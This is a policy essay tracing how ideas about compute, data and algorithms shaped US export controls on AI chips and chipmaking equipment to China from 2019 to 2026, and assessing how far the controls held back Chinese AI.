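Before 2020, American policymakers worried most about data. Buchanan complained in Foreign Affairs that people compared it to oil everywhere from technology marketing to presidential primaries. If data is like oil, the country with the most should do best, and the Chinese government collects an enormous amount.

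In *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition*, a 2020 paper for CSET, Hwang worried that authoritarian states might have easier access to data and could force people to adopt AI systems. They might also have more reason to invest in AI, because it helps with surveillance. He wanted democracies to respond by changing the technology, above all by funding methods that need less real-world data, rather than by collecting more data themselves. He also recommended research on making models fair, private and easier to interpret, so that a democratic public would accept them, and research that would make AI less useful for social control.

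A government could try to offset a rival's advantage in data by developing algorithms that need less of it. But researchers publish their methods, so the rival can use them too. The rival would then lose its advantage only if its extra data stopped helping.

Buchanan replied in Foreign Affairs that compute was the real source of leverage. He pointed out that GPT-3's text and algorithm would have been useless without its enormous computing power. But when inputs are complements, the same argument can be made for any of them. GPT-3's chips, for example, would have been useless without the text.

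The essay's better argument was that the United States and its allies could withhold chips, even if data mattered just as much. A new chip factory cost upward of $20 billion, and some of the machines inside it cost more than $100 million each. The leading factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, and three countries had over 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. China had been trying to build a competitive chip industry since 1977, when its planners expected the job to take several years. It tried again in 2014 with a large national fund, but by the time of the essay it still imported 84 percent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of those produced in China.

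In addition to denial, Buchanan wanted more spending on research, support for Western chipmakers and affordable compute for academics, few of whom could have paid to train GPT-3.

The blog post on the triad points out another weakness in the oil comparison. One barrel of oil can replace another, but a billion consumer records won't help much with building a military targeting system. Simple measures of how much data a country has don't capture this. For example, Chatham House describes a much-cited index of governments' AI readiness that grades data availability partly by how much people use mobile phones and the internet.

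Some of the most useful datasets also belong to no single country. guywj's newsletter *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint* gives the example of the Protein Data Bank, an international archive of protein structures. The datasets that a country owns tend to be less widely useful. The newsletter advises countries that might trade their data for access to frontier models not to hand it over for pretraining, because the model keeps what it has learned and the country has nothing left to withhold. A country would do better to supply data that the model has to look up each time it answers.

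China's leaders have nonetheless treated data as a strategic resource. According to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy*, officials announced incentives in 2015 to treat data as a key factor of production. China later created the first official data markets, and its standards let companies count data as an asset on their balance sheets. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* still lists data among China's advantages, along with manufacturing and skilled people.

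Data has also returned to American policy, mostly with the aim of increasing its supply. *Securing Access to Foreign Data Flows for AI*, from rebuilding.tech, argues that leading developers have already used most of the public web and now need proprietary data, so US trade negotiators should help them license it from friendly countries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Data Crunch* recommends that the government open up its own data, though it agrees that policymakers were right to deal with chips first.

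### Which exports are worth controlling?

In February 2020, six months before Buchanan's two pieces, CSET published Carrick Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*. It considered the inputs one at a time and advised against new controls on most of them.

General AI software was the clearest case. Flynn meant the free libraries that developers use to build models, which he compared to a machine shop that can make many specialized tools. American companies give these libraries away because outsiders improve them without pay and new employees arrive already knowing how to use them. The companies want the software to spread, so they have no reason to help enforce an export ban. Flynn expected a ban to hurt American developers most, since they do much of their work together online.

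Flynn had a similar view of untrained algorithms, meaning methods that haven't yet learned from any data. Many are decades old and anyone can read about them. Controls would also anger researchers whose help the government wants. He recalled the outcry in 2019 when a nonprofit AI laboratory withheld one of its trained models for fear of misuse. If researchers resented a laboratory's own decision, they would be unlikely to welcome a government order.

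Most datasets got the same verdict. The exceptions were those with military uses, and the government's munitions list already covered them.

Trained algorithms and software for a particular job, such as surveillance, were more promising targets for control. Companies spend a lot developing them and make money selling them, so they also want to prevent copying. Flynn thought existing rules could cover these too, though enforcement would still be difficult.

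This part of his analysis is the most outdated. Flynn assumed that each trained system could do only one narrow task, but a single language model can now do thousands, and some of these models are open-weight. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that extended export controls to the parameters, or weights, of advanced models trained on controlled chips. The rule exempted open-weight models, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that this gave other countries a reason to favor them. The government has since rescinded the rule.

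Flynn mainly recommended controlling chipmaking equipment. American companies had 47 percent of the world market, Japanese companies 30 percent and Dutch companies 17 percent, with South Korea and Germany under 3 percent each. The United States needed its allies because Japanese and Dutch companies together sold as much as American ones.

But market shares are a poor guide to chokepoints. A chip factory needs every kind of machine, so one machine that nobody else makes can matter more than a large share of total sales. Flynn's example was photolithography, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon. Only one company made the relevant machines, a few dozen a year at $116 million each, and it couldn't keep up with orders even with the most experienced engineers in the world. The machines are also too large and rare to smuggle easily.

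Flynn opposed broad controls on the chips themselves until stronger equipment controls were in place. Otherwise, he argued, China would put money into its own chip factories, buy the equipment abroad, and stop depending on foreign chips. His evidence was the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. When US export controls stopped Intel from supplying its Xeon processors for the machine, China used a processor of its own design, the SW26010. In less than a year and a half TaihuLight was the fastest supercomputer in the world, and it kept the title for two years. The Chinese chip industry had gained experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that would otherwise have gone to Intel. (Flynn dates the ban to 2016, but he also cites a Wired article about the finished machine from June of that year, so the ban must have come earlier.)

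TaihuLight is suggestive, but it is only one case. A state can more easily give one prestige project all the money and engineers it needs than supply a whole industry with chips. Flynn also notes that the Chinese processors may have been made with imported equipment. If so, TaihuLight supports his advice to control the equipment first and is weaker evidence that China could have replaced the chips without that equipment.

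Buchanan came to a similar conclusion in Foreign Affairs. He thought limits on chipmaking equipment might be the most promising option because China was less likely to develop it alone. The United States had already pressed the Netherlands in 2018 to block the sale of one $150 million machine. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, US controls on equipment for China began as early as 2019, and controls on AI chips followed in 2022. This was roughly the order Flynn had asked for, but the early equipment controls were far from complete, and Buchanan told ChinaTalk he would have liked to move faster and more aggressively on them.

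### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues gave a more general account in 2024 of why compute is easier to control than the other inputs. They identified four properties:

- **Detectable.** Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large building with heavy cooling and power lines. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws over 25 megawatts, before counting cooling.
- **Excludable.** The holder of a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. By contrast, copying a published paper or dataset costs almost nothing. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.
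- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory. There is no comparable way to count good ideas.
- **Concentrated in supply.** The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia has over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center graphics chips.

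Controls on compute also need to cover only a small share of chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centers made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a government can control them without restricting phones and laptops.

They rated each input on the four properties. They also list human capital as an input, because people have to produce the other three and run the training, and they rate the trained model as the output:

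| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Human capital | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated in supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but the overall pattern is hard to dispute. Compute has four high ratings, and data and algorithms have none.

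How much each property matters depends on the policy. A regulator who wants to know which companies are training very large models mainly needs to detect and count the chips. A government trying to hold back a rival depends much more on being able to deny it chips and on there being few suppliers.

A government's control is limited even for chips, because whoever has a chip decides who uses it. A government can ban chip exports, but a rival can still buy smuggled chips or rent chips in another country through the cloud. Sastry and colleagues mention both as ways around the US controls. Detection is also limited, because a satellite image of a data center doesn't show whether the machines inside are training a model or hosting websites.

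Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium, another physical input that is hard to produce and that governments have tracked for decades with some success. They admit that the analogy is imperfect. One important difference is that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models has halved every eight months, on Ho's estimate, while the uranium needed for a bomb has not.

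### Easy to control is not the same as important

None of the four properties measures how much an input contributes to AI. Sastry and colleagues argue separately that compute matters a great deal for leading models and that governments can control it, whereas policy discussions often treat these as a single question.

The scaling law from the last section shows the difference. Take the better-proportioned design with GPT-3's compute, which has 51 billion parameters and reads about 1.02 trillion tokens. Suppose a rival government could take away either nine tenths of the developer's chips or nine tenths of its text. With a tenth of the compute, the developer would shrink both the model and the text by a factor of √10 ≈ 3.2. With a tenth of the text, it could put the same compute into a model ten times as large. Hoffmann's constants then give:

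| | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing withheld | 51 billion | 1.02 trillion | 1.96 |
| A tenth of the compute | 16 billion | 324 billion | 2.07 |
| A tenth of the text | 512 billion | 102 billion | 2.07 |

The two cuts do almost exactly the same damage. In practice, the developer could soften the loss of text by training on what remains several times, but its model would also be much larger and cost more to run. On this measure, text is about as important as chips. The reason to target chips is that nobody can take nine tenths of the world's text away from a Chinese developer.

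A government can also firmly control an input and gain little if its rival finds a substitute. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that this has happened with DeepSeek, crediting its strong and inexpensive model to better memory management and synthetic data (computer-generated training examples). It accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' compute. One successful model doesn't show how much those companies would have achieved with more chips.

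Compute matters much less for some dangerous uses. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of the compute behind GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues also cite a case that controls on large clusters would not have prevented, in which researchers used one graphics chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model.

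### If compute stops being the bottleneck

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge master's dissertation, starts from the same triad but recommends different targets. Kembery argues that current policy depends on the assumption, which he calls "Big Compute", that dangerous models will need huge, expensive clusters that governments can easily find. He expects this assumption to weaken as models get smaller, developers publish more of them, and people learn to improve old models cheaply or train new ones on scattered chips.

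He cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year. At that rate, matching the best models of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car by 2029. The estimate fits Ho's figures once falling chip prices are included.

Kembery wants governments to pay more attention to the rest of the triad. For algorithms, which he takes to include trained weights, he favors letting people use a model without giving them enough information to copy it or remove its safeguards. He also wants governments to monitor online marketplaces where people can anonymously rent scattered computing power, perhaps by requiring identification for rentals above a certain size. He focuses on dangerous information, such as instructions for getting around a model's safeguards, rather than on data in general.

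Part of the disagreement is about goals. Flynn and Buchanan wanted to keep the United States and its allies ahead of China, while Kembery wants to keep dangerous abilities away from anyone who might misuse them. A lead in chips suits the first goal much better than the second. Sastry and colleagues make the same distinction and agree that governments will need other policies for models that take little compute.

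Despite Kembery's arguments for moving beyond chips, algorithms and information remain hard to control because they are hard to detect and easy to copy. He accepts that publishing them is irreversible. For example, users downloaded GPT4chan, a model trained on racist posts, nearly 1,500 times before it was removed from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Controls on weights therefore have to work before publication, while one company still has the only copies. The US government could in principle order American companies to keep their weights private, but it has no such power over DeepSeek.

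## How did the framework lead to controls on chips?

On October 7, 2022, the US government issued rules that required licenses, which it would usually refuse, to sell China the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines for making them. Several of the officials who designed these rules came from CSET, where Buchanan had written about the triad two years earlier. But the triad was only part of the reason for the controls. CSET had recommended controls on chipmaking equipment 19 months before Buchanan's paper, for reasons that did not depend on compute mattering more than data or algorithms. The belief that compute drives AI seems to have mattered much more in the later decision to restrict the chips as well.

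### What the experts advised in 2019

Flynn notes that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 told the Commerce Department to consider controls on emerging technologies. That November, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, asked the public how to identify emerging technologies essential to national security. Digital Watch's *The US government is considering controls on exports of emerging technologies* lists AI, quantum information and additive manufacturing (3D printing) among the technologies the bureau had not yet assessed. *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019) counts 245 comments by the January deadline.

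One of these came from CSET, whose director, Matheny (2019), considered software, chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment and thought only the equipment was a good general target. He grouped algorithms, trained models and datasets as the non-hardware parts of AI, and doubted that anyone could define them clearly enough for a legal control. He expected ambiguous definitions to make conscientious researchers share less than the law allowed and to let brazen ones exploit them, though he made exceptions for a few products, such as tools for censorship and mass surveillance. He also thought chip designs were a poor target, because they are fairly easy to steal.

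Matheny also advised against controlling AI chips, at least for the time being, because other countries would respond by making their own. Chipmaking equipment was much harder to copy, and its cost was doubling about every four years, so a country that took eight years to catch up would face costs four times as high. Existing equipment controls had not prompted anyone to develop replacements.

Flynn's 2020 paper reached much the same conclusions as the letter but wasn't really independent of it. Flynn reused the letter's market shares, its TaihuLight example and some of its sentences almost word for word. His main addition was that chip controls might work later if stronger equipment controls came first.

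Leung and two colleagues, all with ties to the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, were more skeptical of export controls in general. They wanted Washington to rely mainly on education, immigration and cooperation with allies. They thought export controls work best when the countries imposing them dominate the market and the goods are large physical objects that have to pass through a port. Most of AI meets neither condition, but they made an exception for the equipment and expertise needed to design and produce AI chips.

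Their evidence on the costs of controls is weaker. They point out that the US share of the market for satellite components fell from 90 percent in 1995 to 56 percent in 1999, and they partly blame a 1999 law that put communications satellites on the munitions list. Most of that fall must have happened before the law could have had much effect.

So by August 2019, people who disagreed about export controls in general agreed about chipmaking equipment. Their agreement means less than it seems to, because they all belonged to a small circle. Leung and colleagues thank Flynn for his comments. In 2021 Leung and the same two colleagues wrote a review of policy levers with Saif Khan, CSET's specialist in chip supply chains. In that review, Fischer and colleagues thank both Flynn and Matheny.

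The Trump administration did control one kind of AI software. In January 2020, it began to require a license to export certain software for satellite imagery, according to Peterson Institute economist Bown (2020). Flynn thought specialized products like this were suitable for control.

### What officials learned from Huawei

In 2019 the same administration had tried to cut off the Chinese technology company Huawei by barring it from obtaining American technology without a license. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), a history based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes this first attempt as a failure. Suppliers kept selling to Huawei, arguing that goods shipped from outside the United States weren't American exports.

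In 2020 officials turned to the foreign direct product rule, an obscure provision that lets the United States control goods made anywhere in the world with American inputs or know-how. The Commerce Department could now stop TSMC from supplying Huawei, even with chips that had never entered the United States. It also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and the administration pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of ASML's most advanced machines.

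A government can use a chokepoint only if it has the legal power to close it, which the triad does not address. The US government showed in the Huawei case that it had this power. Chris McGuire led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI and national security. He told The Wire China that his colleagues had found a chokepoint in the chip supply chain and that the Trump administration had demonstrated the tools to use it.

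The commission's 2021 report also gave priority to equipment. In a passage quoted by Abdelhady, a lawyer, it recommended export controls to protect American and allied advantages in AI hardware, "in particular in semiconductor manufacturing equipment".

### From CSET to the White House

Khan, Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had co-written reports at CSET urging the United States and its allies to tighten their control over chips and equipment. By 2021 all three had joined the Biden administration, along with Matheny and McGuire. Buchanan also includes Teddy Collins in the small group that pushed for the policy. Gregory Allen of CSIS, another Washington think tank, considers CSET and the commission the two most influential outside institutions on the subject.

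The evidence for the group's influence includes former officials' accounts of what it did in government, not just its members' shared work history. According to The Wire China, the group had instructions to start work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition. It later extended the plan to AI chips and used the foreign direct product rule to stop companies in other countries from supplying China. Several former officials describe Chhabra as a key architect of the policy who got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. But the early instructions suggest that people above the CSET group already wanted to control equipment.

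President Biden approved the controls by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands were still going slowly. Nvidia was preparing to begin full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get it. In August, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan and China responded with large military exercises, the administration told Nvidia that it would need licenses to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China. One former official said that the exercises made the work more urgent but that the controls weren't a response to them, so the exercises help explain the timing but not the choice of chips.

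### Why they added the chips

In 2019 Matheny had advised against controlling AI chips, but three years later his former colleagues were controlling them. The change came partly because they were also restricting equipment, as Flynn had recommended, and because the restrictions on Huawei had shown them how to stop TSMC from supplying the chips instead.

They had also become more confident that compute mattered. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he became convinced around 2018 to 2020, when researchers were working out the scaling laws. He calls OpenAI's 2020 paper probably the strongest technical signal, because it gave mathematical support to an intuition that only a few people had. GPT-3 then gave him more evidence that large investments in AI would produce more capable systems. But he says that in 2021 the group could not yet prove that compute was so important.

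This seems a fair description of the evidence at the time. The 2020 paper was wrong about how to divide compute between parameters and text, but right that models would keep improving with more compute. If officials had waited for proof, they might not have acted until after ChatGPT came out, nearly two months after the rules. Scaling laws showed that compute was valuable, but they could not show whether China would find substitutes or smuggle in the chips it needed.

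When Buchanan explains where his conviction came from, he mentions his Foreign Affairs essay but not the triad. The essay argued for paying more attention to compute and less to data, so the group seems to have brought into government an argument about compute rather than a plan to find levers for all three parts of the triad.

Buchanan is of course an advocate looking back on a policy he is proud of. He would change little about it, but with hindsight he would have:

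- considered using the foreign direct product rule to ban nearly all sales of chipmaking equipment to China, instead of negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese
- restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, much earlier
- set the 2022 chip limits by performance density (computing power relative to the chip's size), which the government adopted in 2023.

He thinks the best argument against the policy was that the government could not enforce it, because the Bureau of Industry and Security has too little money. He doesn't accept this argument, but he says he would also have strengthened enforcement.

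### Sullivan's speech

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, set out the new approach in a speech on September 16, 2022. In the text published by the White House, he credits advances in the three parts of the triad, "computing hardware, algorithmic design, and large-scale datasets", with discoveries in virtually every scientific field. His staff included several people from CSET.

But this is weak evidence that the triad influenced the controls. The Obama White House had used the same three-part division in 2016, before CSET existed. Sullivan used it only to explain why computing was one of three important families of technology, along with biotechnology and clean energy, and he didn't propose a policy for each input.

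Sullivan's argument for export controls, later in the speech, has a different basis. The United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in certain key technologies. Sullivan said this was no longer enough for foundational ones, such as advanced logic and memory chips, where the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". An official could accept this argument without any view about how AI improves. The argument also has a documented connection to the rules. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), the bureau used Sullivan's phrase to explain them at a public briefing on October 13.

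Sullivan also cited the controls imposed on Russia earlier that year as proof that export controls could wear down an adversary. The plan for China had helped to inspire the Russia controls. Two people told The Wire China that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the United States wouldn't do to Russia what it was already planning to do to China.

At an event on September 30, a week before the rules came out, Chhabra explained more fully how officials chose their targets. In the transcript, Brookings' *Global China* (2022), he says they looked for technologies that take a rival a long time to reproduce. He said it made no sense to restrict something China could copy overnight or buy from another country. He also said there was a fairly broad consensus on the central role of chipmaking equipment. This is very close to what Matheny and Leung had written in 2019.

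Chhabra said the limits on AI chips combined computing power with interconnect speed, which is how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips. Interconnect speed matters for large language models, which developers train on thousands of chips at once, and for supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions. He mentioned large language models as a concern, and he also mentioned weapons development. The limits fit either purpose, so it's impossible to tell from them which one officials cared about more.

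### What the rules covered and why

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the legal text and the official reasons. It added advanced chips, and computers containing them, to the list of controlled goods, and it restricted goods meant for Chinese supercomputers. It also restricted equipment for advanced chip factories in China and limited the help Americans could give those factories. The bureau's press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the thresholds for a factory: logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometers or below, working memory of 18 nanometers or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers.

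The official reasons for the controls were mostly military. The bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and run autonomous systems. It also cited surveillance of Chinese citizens. The bureau mentioned AI often, but mainly as a tool for the military and the police.

Buchanan says that everything in this justification was true and that the policy made sense even without very powerful AI. But official reasons don't reliably reveal motives. Export controls have to serve national security or foreign policy, so officials would probably have given similar reasons whatever they expected from language models.

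The US government was already keeping high-end chips from some organizations in China on nuclear grounds five years before Buchanan named the triad. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it restricted four Chinese organizations in February 2015 because of supercomputers it believed were used in nuclear weapons work. This was apparently the ban behind the TaihuLight story, since Matheny cites an April 2015 article about Intel's lost supercomputer sales.

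No single explanation accounts for all of the rules:

| What the rules did | What best explains it |
|---|---|
| Limited chips by computing power and interconnect speed | Concern about large-scale computing, for AI or weapons |
| Restricted goods for Chinese supercomputers | Nuclear and missile research |
| Tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations | Earlier blacklists, from 2015 to 2021 |
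| Covered some chips made outside the United States | The Huawei precedent |
| Restricted equipment for advanced logic chips | Concentrated supply, as in CSET's 2019 letter |
| Restricted equipment for flash memory | Sullivan's aim of a large lead in chips generally |
| Added no controls on training data or AI algorithms | The difficulty of enforcing them |

The treatment of memory is good evidence that AI wasn't the only aim. Flash memory mainly stores files, while high-bandwidth memory feeds data to an AI chip as it works. The rules made it harder for China to manufacture advanced flash memory, but the government did not restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory until December 2024. Officials who cared only about AI would have started with high-bandwidth memory.

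### Did the government follow Flynn's advice?

The U.S. rules on chipmaking equipment took effect on October 7, 2022, and the rules on chips followed two weeks later. However, Nvidia had already received a letter in August requiring it to get a license to export its most advanced AI chips to China.

But the chip controls were much stronger. The bureau applied new foreign direct product rules to advanced chips and supercomputers but not to chipmaking equipment in general. TSMC could not make the restricted chips for Chinese customers, but Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell China many of the machines that American companies no longer could. This was close to the combination Flynn had warned against, since it gave China a strong reason to make its own chips and let it buy much of the equipment.

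The administration knew about the gap. Alan Estevez, the senior Commerce official in charge, called acting alone a "down payment" to show allies that the United States was willing to bear some of the cost. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to follow in January 2023. Lobbying may also have contributed to the gap. One person familiar with the discussions told The Wire China that American equipment makers had persuaded many officials to keep the rules narrow, which preserved much of their business in China. Nvidia opposed any limit and had less success.

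Flynn had also wanted the government to keep allowing chip sales to China and block only those to suspicious buyers or for suspicious uses. The bureau had come to doubt that such controls could work. It wrote that China's policy of merging its civilian and military industries made it harder to tell which goods would end up in weapons. The bureau gave this as a reason for limiting American help to Chinese chipmakers, but the argument applies equally well to AI chips, because a company that buys them for a chatbot can easily put them to another use.

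### Donors, lobbyists and the idea of a race

Critics put more emphasis on the people behind the policy and their funders. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, an analyst of China's technology industry, traces the controls partly to compute governance, the idea of controlling AI by controlling the hardware, which developed among researchers worried about AI safety. He also traces them to a general enthusiasm in Washington for chokepoints. He adds that CSET received major funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, and that former CSET staff heavily influenced Sullivan.

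The second source is the idea of "weaponized interdependence", in which a country uses its central place in a global network to cut others off. This idea applies to banking as much as to chips, so it does not depend on a theory of AI. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes how supporters see the chip controls as an example of this strategy, but is more pessimistic itself because of the record of CoCom, the Western system of technology controls during the Cold War. CoCom's restrictions kept expanding, which weakened enforcement, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies.

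Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a similar account of the CSET group and adds that technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China to win contracts and avoid regulation. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder.

The funding and the careers are well documented, but they aren't evidence that a donor chose the policy. In its first advice to the government, CSET recommended against controlling AI chips. Triolo also thinks a general worry about misuse became a focus on China in 2021 and 2022, but CSET's letter and Buchanan's essay were already largely about competition with China.

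Company lobbying explains even less about October 2022. Nvidia and the equipment makers stood to lose sales, and they fought the controls. Transformer itself says that senior officials became increasingly concerned about human-level AI after the release of ChatGPT, which is too late to explain the original rules. (It also lists model weights among the things restricted in October 2022, but the government did not try to control those until January 2025.)

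Anthropic has lobbied for tighter chip controls, and some of the officials later went to work there. Chhabra is now its head of national security policy, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, and Buchanan advises it. These jobs came after the rules, but they are a reason to be a little cautious about both men's recollections of the policy.

### Too small a circle?

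Triolo's criticism of how the administration made the decision is stronger. He argues that nobody brought together a wider group of people who understood China, supply chains and the chip companies' plans. The administration did consult several departments and its closest allies. Buchanan describes a slow process, and thinks it right that officials faced tough scrutiny before cutting off such a large country from such an important technology. But most of that scrutiny came from inside governments.

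The public had less say than in 2018, when the Commerce Department asked for comments before deciding anything. This time it restricted the equipment immediately and accepted comments afterwards, until December 12. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the need was too urgent to follow the usual procedure for emerging technologies, which includes a public comment period.

The administration had a reasonable case for moving quickly. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, thought it got the timing, scope and scale right, despite some flaws. A long public consultation would have given Chinese companies time to stock up on H100s. But during a consultation, outside engineers might have noticed that the limits were easy to design around. Nvidia soon produced modified versions of both restricted chips for the Chinese market, and the government took a year to ban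 them.

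## Did restricting chips hold back Chinese AI?

Chip restrictions probably held back Chinese AI, but by months rather than years. Chinese companies have far less compute than American ones, and some of them say this slows their work. Yet their best models are only about six to nine months behind, partly because they rent chips abroad and train on the answers of American models. It is harder to say how much of the shortage the restrictions caused, because Chinese companies also have less money to spend on chips.

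### What a shortage of chips should cause

If compute is the binding input (the one that limits progress when the others are plentiful), a country that loses access to chips should fall behind in several ways, but not all at once. Lennart Heim, a compute specialist then at the research organization RAND, described this process in *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a ChinaTalk interview from around the end of 2024.

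A chip shortage should limit a country's other AI work before it stops the country from training a single competitive model. Leading models at the time needed about 20,000 chips to train, and a large country can find that many even under strict controls. But with fewer chips overall, researchers run fewer experiments and so discover fewer better methods. A company may be able to serve only one million users instead of ten million, which leaves it with less data to learn from and less revenue to buy its next set of chips. The country should become unable to match leading models only when the largest training runs need hundreds of thousands or millions of chips.

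One Chinese model, whether impressive or disappointing, can't show whether the controls work, which makes the theory hard to test. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year while the United States kept a large advantage in total compute. Supporters of the controls who accept this forecast can't also cite a gap between the models as proof that the controls work. Better evidence is total compute, how often companies release large models, and what happens to those companies when they lose a source of chips.

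### The rules after October 2022

The H800, one of the chips Nvidia modified for China, was about as good for training as the chips it replaced. Heim thinks the United States lost a year by allowing its sale until October 2023, when the government tightened the limits. Restrictions on high-bandwidth memory followed in December 2024. Heim expected them to affect running models more than training them, because running a model takes more memory for each calculation.

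In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, with countries sorted into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but most of it remained in the regulations for another year and a half.

The US changed its policy on particular chips more than once. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold none in China in the quarter ending in July. The administration then agreed to license the H20 again in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

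The most important recent change is a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips outside China, which took effect on November 19, 2026. US export law had covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet, so a Chinese company could rent restricted Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS, 2026).

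Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from a law firm, explains how it works. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

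12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is a small fraction of what a leading training run needs. A company can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among several linked sites, because the limit applies to their combined compute. The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centers that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

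As of December 3, 2026, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun.

### How large is the compute gap?

Estimates of the American advantage in compute are all large, but they measure different things. The Carnegie Endowment reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the current ratio of American to Chinese compute at 9 to 1. Dan Wang, a writer on China's technology industry, puts it at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026).

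Counting the chips located in China misses those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Even inside China, nobody outside the government has a reliable list of who owns which chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* suggests that the US government may not have one either. The article adds up different chips as "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. This measure is convenient but incomplete, because a chip with slow memory or poor software will run well below its peak speed much of the time.

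In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of a large Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling units on the buildings, calculated how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate the power available for computers. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably filled the buildings. They estimate that the campus holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in all.

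They found only two other Chinese sites likely to be as large. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger. The estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

However, Chinese companies also use data centers abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, puts the foreign cloud capacity available to China in 2026 at about a million H100-equivalents. Its forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027 predates the November rule.

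The table compares these amounts. The Ascend 910C figure is the 907,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold by March 2026, multiplied by 0.76, the speed of each chip relative to an H100. The last row is a possible total for H200 exports in 2026 that CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same peak speed.

| Chips | H100-equivalents |
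|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger campus | 81,000 |
| All Ascend 910C chips sold by March 2026 | 690,000 |
| Foreign cloud capacity available to China in 2026 | 1 million |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| Three million H200s | 3 million |

If these figures are roughly right, China gets more compute from foreign clouds than from all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March, so the remote-access rule could matter more than any earlier change since 2023. A single licensing decision can also have a large effect. According to CFR, three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

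### How far behind are the models?

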